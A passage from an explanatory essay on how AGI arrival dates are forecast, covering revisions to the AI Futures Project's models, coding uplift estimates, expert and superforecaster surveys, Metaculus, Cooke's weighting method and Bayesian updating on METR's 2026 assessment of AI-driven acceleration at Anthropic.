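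Earlier corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had a larger effect. The most important accounted for software improvements becoming harder to find, which added 13 months. Altogether, the changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

Another objection was that the simulation for the second method did not use the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. It used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, with an 80% range for Lifland from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had informed these dates. The fit depended on a guess about the highest possible score. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, it came out close to the best score AI had already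 achieved, although people had scored about twice as high. The data were therefore too weak to settle the date without some judgement, but a reader could easily have thought the date came from the curve.

The two sides also disagreed about whether such a model is worth using. titotal thinks people should not base important decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or successful tests against data. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that combining intuition with a model is better. The episode partly supports both views. By its authors' later standards, the model's output was off by more than two years, but critics could find the mistakes because the authors had published their assumptions and code.

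### The December 2025 rebuild

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model converts METR's trend in time horizon by date into a relationship between time horizon and effective compute. The forecaster guesses the time horizon that the Automated Coder requires, and the model calculates how much effective compute that would take. It then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, given forecasts of computing power and the number of researchers, with AI doing a growing share of the research.

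With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the original model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from AI speeding up research less before the milestone. Slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added another. Changes to other inputs accounted for the rest. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

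Drawing thousands of samples could not have revealed this problem, because sampling varies only the inputs and every run uses the same equations. If the equations leave out something that slows progress, all the runs will tend to give dates that are too early.

The new model also depended heavily on the time horizon. According to METR, changing one of the model's 33 parameters, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller but still large effect with his own inputs. When he assumed that each doubling took the same amount of progress, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed a doubling time of about four months, as in the recent data, the date became 2030.

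METR's simpler model avoids the problem by leaving out the time horizon. Instead, it assumes that AI was doing between 25% and 50% of AI research and development in January 2026. But METR calls its parameter values "basically educated guesses", and it could not test the model on earlier years because there had been so little automation before 2025. Having fewer inputs makes it easier to see which guesses matter, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

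In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues revised two important inputs. Measurements of new models and a new version of METR's test suggested a faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one. He based this second change on his favorable impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on measurements. It removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

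### From time horizon to uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's or a team's work. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extend than the time horizon, but that the data was lacking. By August 2026, he and his colleagues thought there was enough data to try. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a method based on uplift and another based on AI companies' revenue.

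They came to prefer uplift mainly because its threshold is clearer than the time horizon's, which might not be finite. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how the horizon will grow. Uplift is closer to the milestone, which is AI becoming more useful to a company than its human programmers, but it is much harder to measure.

The simplest version of the method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, so the number of doublings is

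log₂(19/1) = 4.25.

At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

One is subtracted from the uplift because, by Amdahl's law, the result equals f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to human work when AI does a share f of the coding. This ratio grows exponentially when the automated share follows a standard S-shaped curve over time. Under the same law, an uplift of 2x means AI does half the work, and 20x means it does 95%.

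The following table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time:

| Inputs | Doublings | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
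| 32x needed for the Automated Coder | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast, while Lifland's original range for the required horizon covers five years.

The full model also accounts for AI speeding up research and for changes in the growth of computing power, and it projects that uplift will accelerate somewhat. After weighting the three methods and adjusting the results, Kokotajlo had a median of November 2027, Halstead of January 2029 and Lifland of January 2030. Their 90% dates ranged from April 2030 for Kokotajlo to October 2070 for Lifland.

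### Evidence for the present uplift

The most direct evidence comes from METR's trials, in which open-source programmers did some randomly chosen tasks with AI and others without. In early 2025, the tasks done with AI took 19% longer, although the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) found that AI reduced the time by 18% (an uplift of 1.22x) for programmers who had taken part in the first one and by 4% (1.04x) for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true uplift could be much higher, because programmers tended to avoid the trial, or keep certain tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help a lot. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

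Surveys give higher figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven of its own staff completed AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain from AI, because people choose AI for the tasks where it saves the most time, including some they would not otherwise have done.

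Kokotajlo's forecast is about the leading AI companies, where uplift may be higher than elsewhere. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026, the average was 4x. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect there without relying on employees' impressions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. Under a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work, total research output rises by

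8^0.5 = 2.83.

The estimate stays between about 2.75x and 2.91x for a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can replace other research work. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work, so only an enormous coding speed-up could explain eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if coding is a good substitute, because researchers will spend more time on it.

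The usefulness of the extra code matters much more. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. Kwa estimates that if the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps most with less important code, the uplift for research as a whole is between 1.84x and 2.08x. His formula then implies an uplift of about 3.4x to 4.3x for coding alone, well above Kokotajlo's 2x. Researchers may also be producing code of little value because AI makes it easy and fun to write. Kwa's central estimate for research is 2.5x, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

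Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. This doesn't contradict Kwa, because overall progress depends on computing power as well as researchers. Using one estimate of how much each contributes, he calculates that a researcher uplift of 2.83x would make overall progress 1.77 times as fast. Anyone who reports an uplift figure therefore has to state whose work it covers and what counts as output, because a forecaster who puts a research figure into a model of coding will get the wrong date.

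### Evidence for its growth and the threshold

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. But the later survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the long-term capability trend for Anthropic's models. Correcting for this gives about 3.5 months per doubling. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, two researchers he respects, thought growth was slower.

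Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. As with the time horizon, a constant error would leave the doubling time unchanged, but the error may have grown if employees became more enthusiastic as the technology improved. If the first figure was accurate and the true uplift at the second survey was 2x instead of 4x, there would have been only two doublings, and the corrected doubling time would be about 6.3 months.

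The 20x threshold is a judgement based on the full model, which gives 32x at the median. The forecasters chose a lower number because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people, and the model leaves this out. No company has reached the Automated Coder, so nobody can check either number.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges of 1.4x to 3.5x for the present uplift, 3.5 to 7 months for the doubling time and 10x to 41x for the threshold. If the inputs are independent, and uplift minus one and the doubling time follow lognormal distributions, there is a 10% chance of reaching the threshold within 11 months, a 50% chance within 21 months and a 90% chance within 34 months. Knowing the threshold exactly would narrow the 80% range for the arrival date from 23 months to 20, knowing the present uplift would narrow it to about 19, and knowing the doubling time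 would narrow it to 17. Better evidence on how fast uplift is growing would therefore help the most. A randomised trial repeated every few months could provide that evidence, but METR's experience suggests that fewer and fewer programmers will agree to work without AI.

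## The judgement of experts, forecasters and crowds

Many inputs to models of AI progress are guesses by the models' builders. A researcher can also skip the model and ask people who know the field when a technology will arrive. These people use judgement, weighing whatever evidence they have without setting out a calculation.

### From a few answers to a whole curve

Few people could draw a complete probability distribution over arrival dates, so researchers usually ask for three points on it. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that the milestone will have arrived within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate how many years it will take for the probability of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

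In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on two surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023. They randomly assigned half the respondents to each question format, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, and averaged the individual probabilities for each year to get the pooled forecast.

The gamma distribution describes waiting times with two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as it is for a decaying atom. When k is greater than 1, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises towards 1/θ.

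Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from the 2023 survey on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were 5 years for a 10% probability, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years passes within two percentage points of all three. But it also gives probabilities for dates that nobody asked about, with about 1% on arrival within a year and less than 1% after more than a century. Someone who gives 90% within 50 years might think that the other 10% is mostly "never". The fitted curve instead has a hazard rate of just over 5% a year from then on, which puts nearly all of that 10% before year 100.

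A curve with two parameters cannot usually pass through three points, so fitting can also change the answers people gave. One respondent gave a 90% probability of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He attributes these to the fitting rule, which minimised the squared error in the probabilities and so treated the difference between 90% and 99.98% as small.

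The same can happen when researchers fit curves to published forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to the last two figures. The curve gave a probability of 24% by 2030, more than twice the 10% in Karnofsky's forecast for 2036. Epoch AI warned that the curve would not match some of his beliefs.

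In a large survey, these distortions mostly cancel out. Adamczewski tried curves that passed exactly through all three points, and the pooled result hardly changed. The method of pooling mattered more. If four people give 5% and a fifth gives 90%, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, many respondents gave probabilities near zero even for 2100, while many others were nearly certain it would happen by then. The mean curve lies between the two groups and resembles few respondents' views. Because of the doubters, it does not reach 80% until 2843.

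### "Every task" and "every occupation"

AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016 and received replies from 352 researchers, 21% of those it contacted, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 it wrote to 18,459 working email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. It offered them $50 and described the topic vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. It received 2,778 replies (15%), and checks found no large non-response bias. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

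The respondents were asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some gave dates for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both versions told them to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be nearly the same, and occupations should come first if there is any difference. In all three surveys they came much later:

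| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This gap is just as clear in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it. In the 2023 fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% probability of automating every task within 40 years, but only a 10% probability of automating every occupation within 50 years. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because there were 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

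Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of all occupations than for all tasks. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular hard job may have reminded them of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the later dates are better considered. But people may also find it hard to imagine a familiar profession disappearing, whatever the evidence. The questions also differed in their assumptions, since only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

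The format of the question also affected the forecasts. For every task, people who gave years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34 years.

The researchers' evidence about human-level AI was evidently too weak to keep the wording of the question from affecting their answers. Physicists would give the same half-life for iodine-131 however the question was worded, because they have measured it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI advanced quickly on many fronts, and the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Asking about every "occupation" instead of every "task" changed the date by five times as much. Most respondents probably worked out an answer on the spot, and the wording affected which considerations came to mind.

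The surveys are better evidence of changes in opinion than of the dates themselves. If a wording pushes everyone's dates later by a similar amount each time, the shift between surveys is still informative, and from 2022 to 2023 the dates under both wordings moved earlier. Readers interested in the dates themselves should look at both wordings, but they often see only one. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for human-level AI, six of which gave only the date from the question about tasks. He prefers to pool the two sets of answers, which, with his other changes, gives a 20% probability by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling avoids selective quotation, but both answers are unstable and combining them does not make the result more stable.

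### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know the technology, but few of them have practised forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 subject experts and 80 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction and Mathematical Olympiad forecasts described earlier. Over four months, they worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar and the institute describe the tournament's design and its results for AI.

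One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which replaces a disputed definition with a named judge. Another asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a particular Atari game. The median answers were:

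| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Advanced AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

After months of argument, the experts were more than twice as confident as the superforecasters that AGI would arrive by 2050. The two groups disagreed about most topics in the tournament, and most of all about AI. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts, five of them AI experts, answered the question about AGI, which is fewer people than the size of the tournament suggests.

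Experience in forecasting did not remove the effect of wording. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the 20.5% they had given in the tournament for 2050, even though the later date allowed 20 more years. The experts gave 25% for 2070, after 45.5% for 2050. Some difference is reasonable, because the survey used a more demanding definition, had more respondents and did not reward accuracy. Still, a number quoted as the forecasters' view of AGI could be very different depending on which question it came from.

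The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track how the same people change their minds over time, which a single survey cannot do. LEAP surveys the same groups every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions.

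LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Asked when this will happen if it does, experts gave a median of 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

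The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% probability that the panel never reaches agreement this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the experts roughly a 20% probability of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Their overall median is therefore around 2057. (This is approximate, since the medians of two separate questions need not belong to the same person.)

Even 2050 is later than 2047, the year AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for AI doing every task. LEAP's date would be expected to be earlier, because its milestone leaves out physical work and AI had improved for three more years. Part of the gap may be because LEAP's milestone requires a commercial product and agreement from a majority of the panel. The forecasts also came from different groups of experts.

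To measure how forecasts had changed since 2025, the institute compared answers to a question about how important AI will be by 2040. The question used a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the mean forecast rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, halving the gap between the two groups. These changes cannot be converted into a number of years, and the institute gave no earlier AGI date for comparison.

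Asking respondents to predict what the panel will think means that each question eventually has a clear answer, but it can confuse them. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a question that asked what percentage of panellists would choose the "rapid" scenario, out of several, as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The respondent could sensibly answer 26%, the probability-weighted average of those shares, or 5%, the most likely share. The institute corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

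### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone submit a probability distribution and continuously combines the submissions. About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert questioners can send it text, images and audio and try to unmask it. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on exam questions in many subjects and solve interview-level programming problems. In late November 2026, the Metaculus estimate was 15 April 2030.

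That is about two decades earlier than LEAP's date, but the milestones differ. A system could meet all the Metaculus criteria and still be unable to do an accountant's or a lawyer's job, though LEAP's milestone requires no robotics. The Metaculus forecasters are also volunteers, who may follow AI more closely than most people. Nobody has put both questions to both groups, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions.

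The Metaculus estimate for the question Barnett wrote in 2020 has moved back and forth. It was April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 by October of that year, and November 2030 by mid-2026, when half of the probability lay between March 2028 and October 2036. Comparing only the first and last of these estimates would make the forecast look stable.

Crowds can also contradict themselves when each date is a separate question. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* listed an 80% probability of AGI before 2039 and a 78% probability before 2040. AGI cannot be less likely to arrive by a later date, so at least one of these was wrong. The error is small, and it cannot arise when each forecaster submits a whole probability distribution over dates.

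### What judgement adds

People who work in a field know things that aren't in any dataset, such as which approaches failed without anyone publishing the failure, what laboratories plan to do next and how a new model behaves in daily use. Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6, which changed his forecast, is one example. People can also combine evidence that doesn't fit in one model, such as a base rate, a trend in test scores and the mood of a legislature.

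In its 2023 review, Epoch AI compared five forecasts from explicit models with five from judgement. After weighting by how far its staff trusted each one, the models had a pooled median of 2089 and the judgements 2045. Epoch AI thought it likely that the people had paid more attention to recent progress, which several of the models ignored. (It pooled the two sets by different methods, which accounts for some of the gap.)

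An outsider cannot check a judgement the way titotal checked the code behind AI 2027, but written reasons at least let a reader see whether a forecast depends on a claim that is false or out of date. Murphy and colleagues collected 1.7 million words of such reasons from LEAP's participants.

Judgement cannot supply evidence that nobody has. No one has seen how much work remains before AGI, and asking more people doesn't change that. If each person's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n people has variance

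σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging forecasts cancels out individual forecasters' errors but not the errors they share. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, the average of a thousand forecasts is about as accurate as the average of three forecasts with independent errors.

AI forecasters rely on much of the same information, including one another's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, teams arguing for early dates cited Cotra's report, the Metaculus estimate and the AI Impacts survey. If the tournament, the survey and Metaculus point to similar dates, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be.

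AI systems can now produce judgements as well. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to other kinds of question. AI systems make it easy to get a careful forecast of AGI, but like human forecasters, they have to work from the existing evidence.

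### Cooke's method

Averaging experts' judgements gives a careless expert as much weight as a good one. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out an alternative method that weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. Volcanologists have used it to assess the danger from the volcano on Montserrat.

Each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% value for the quantity of interest, and does the same for a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know and the expert does not. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle one, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Let pᵢ be these four expected shares and sᵢ the shares that actually occur. The mismatch is

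I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. For N seed questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get zero weight. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

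Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The first expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert's contain 0, 3, 3 and 4, which gives a score of 0.008 because four answers were higher than values the expert had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Narrow ranges would earn the second expert some credit, but rarely enough to offset a hundredfold difference in calibration, so the first expert's view would determine almost the whole result.

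The weight given to each group could noticeably change a forecast of AGI. Giving the tournament's superforecasters and experts equal weight puts the probability of AGI by 2050 at 33%, while giving the experts nine times as much weight as the superforecasters raises it to 43%. Their answers to short-run questions might justify giving the experts somewhat more weight, since superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

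It is hard to find seed questions that test the right skill. LEAP has many questions whose answers will be known soon. It has asked how long METR's 80% time horizon will be at the end of 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers others on technology companies' valuations and hiring. But someone can predict next year's test scores by extending a trend, without knowing what AI would need to do every professional's job. Seed questions closer to that problem would have to be about earlier technologies, whose dates an expert may already know, or about AI milestones that are decades away.

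Cooke's score also treats the ten answers as independent, although AI milestones tend to come early or late together. The second expert's score of 0.008 could therefore come from a single misjudgement about the pace of AI.

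## How a new finding is weighed

When new evidence arrives, a forecaster must decide how far to change an existing forecast, whether it came from a base rate, a trend, a model or a panel of experts. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought some of its forecasts forward by about a year or more because of a report on a single company. Critics thought the change was too large. Bayes' rule in probability theory specifies how far to change a forecast, but the two sides disagreed about its inputs.

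### The Bayes factor

The Bayes factor of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is under one hypothesis than under another. If E is the finding and H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses,

Bayes factor = P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂).

To update, a person multiplies their odds on H₁ against H₂ by the Bayes factor. A finding therefore changes the odds only if it was more probable under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, and both were 95% sure that an AI system would break a particular test record this year. If a system does, the Bayes factor is 1, and an onlooker has no reason to move towards either forecaster, however impressive the record is.

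Now suppose someone puts 20% on a "fast" hypothesis, that AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal, and 80% on a "slow" one. They then learn that AI has made overall AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast. This had a 40% probability under the fast hypothesis and 4% under the slow one, so the Bayes factor is 10. The odds on the fast hypothesis go from 1:4 to 10:4, and the person's credence in it rises from 20% to 71%. (The 4% comes from a real forecast, described below. The other figures are invented.)

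The finding raises the credence in the fast hypothesis, even though it was less likely than not under that hypothesis, because it was much less likely under the slow one. If its probability under the fast hypothesis had been 20% instead of 40%, the Bayes factor would have been 5 and the credence would have risen to 56%.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,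 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

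The confidence interval does not cover every source of doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

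Whether the finding is surprising depends largely on the choice between 1.9x and 1.4x. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the 1.9x figure implies that AI alone made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast, and the 1.4x figure implies 1.32 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) A speed-up of 1.32x is barely above that range, while 1.72x is far above it.

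Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing material also includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. Even the people who saw this evidence thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

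### A jump or a faster trend

The scores of Anthropic's public models fit two explanations. Progress may have sped up, or it may have jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A faster trend would bring distant milestones forward much more than a single jump would. But if both explanations predicted the public scores about equally well, the Bayes factor between them is close to 1.

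METR's graph also included unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that their scores rule out the single jump, and notes that they raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9x, from about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic document. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026) combined the two explanations in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also matched the data quite well. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution would then be 1.5x instead of 1.72x. The unreleased models' scores are strong evidence against a jump alone, but they don't show how much of the gain came from a jump.

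### From the finding to a date

Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's revised forecasts five days after METR's assessment. They calculated that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, the group's model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November below 4%. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had said that better models and evidence made the group "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts.

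To use the finding, the forecasters kept the model and its input distributions but discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate. This applies Bayes's rule to thousands of hypotheses at once, since each run is a hypothesis about how AI progress works. If 4% of 10,000 runs match, the new forecast comes from those 400. In the matching runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher, defined as one that a company would choose over the best human researchers, was February 2027.

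Adding a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026, made the forecast later. This is because the speed-up had grown more slowly between May and November than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure.

Filtering treats the model's equations as correct, but such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt them. The matching runs have unusual combinations of inputs, so the forecast now depends on parts of the model that had mattered little before. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusions. They also made several simpler forecasts:

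| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Filter the full model on 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

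The agreement between the methods counts for less because they draw heavily on information from one company. Still, most of them point to 2027 without relying on the few matching runs. All the group's forecasters now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than the others did, had given it a 50% probability of arriving before 2029. The group said METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

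### Computing power as a rival cause

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but became less comfortable with them over the following weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training models, but not in that used for experiments. Researchers need experiments to find out which of their ideas work.

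He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much of this computing power as the old trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI. That would account for about a quarter of the acceleration METR measured. Tadepalli thinks an increase of this kind is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a follow-up, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for it brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

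A finding is weaker evidence for a hypothesis when something else could also have caused it, because that makes the finding more probable under the other hypothesis. In the earlier illustration, suppose the person learns only that progress has roughly doubled, not why. If extra experiments could easily cause such a doubling, its probability under the slow hypothesis might be 20% instead of 4%. The Bayes factor would drop from 10 to 2, and the person's credence in the fast hypothesis would rise to only 33%.

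However, Tadepalli argues from what would be sensible for Anthropic, not from figures on its experiments. METR may have seen such figures and allowed for them in its 80% guess, but outsiders cannot tell because of the redactions.

The two sides may also mean different things by "due to AI". If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, both the extra productivity and the extra experiments could count as due to AI, since neither would have happened without it. A forecaster still needs to separate them, because the computing power for experiments depends on money and chips, while AI's help to researchers can grow with each new model.

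### What employees report

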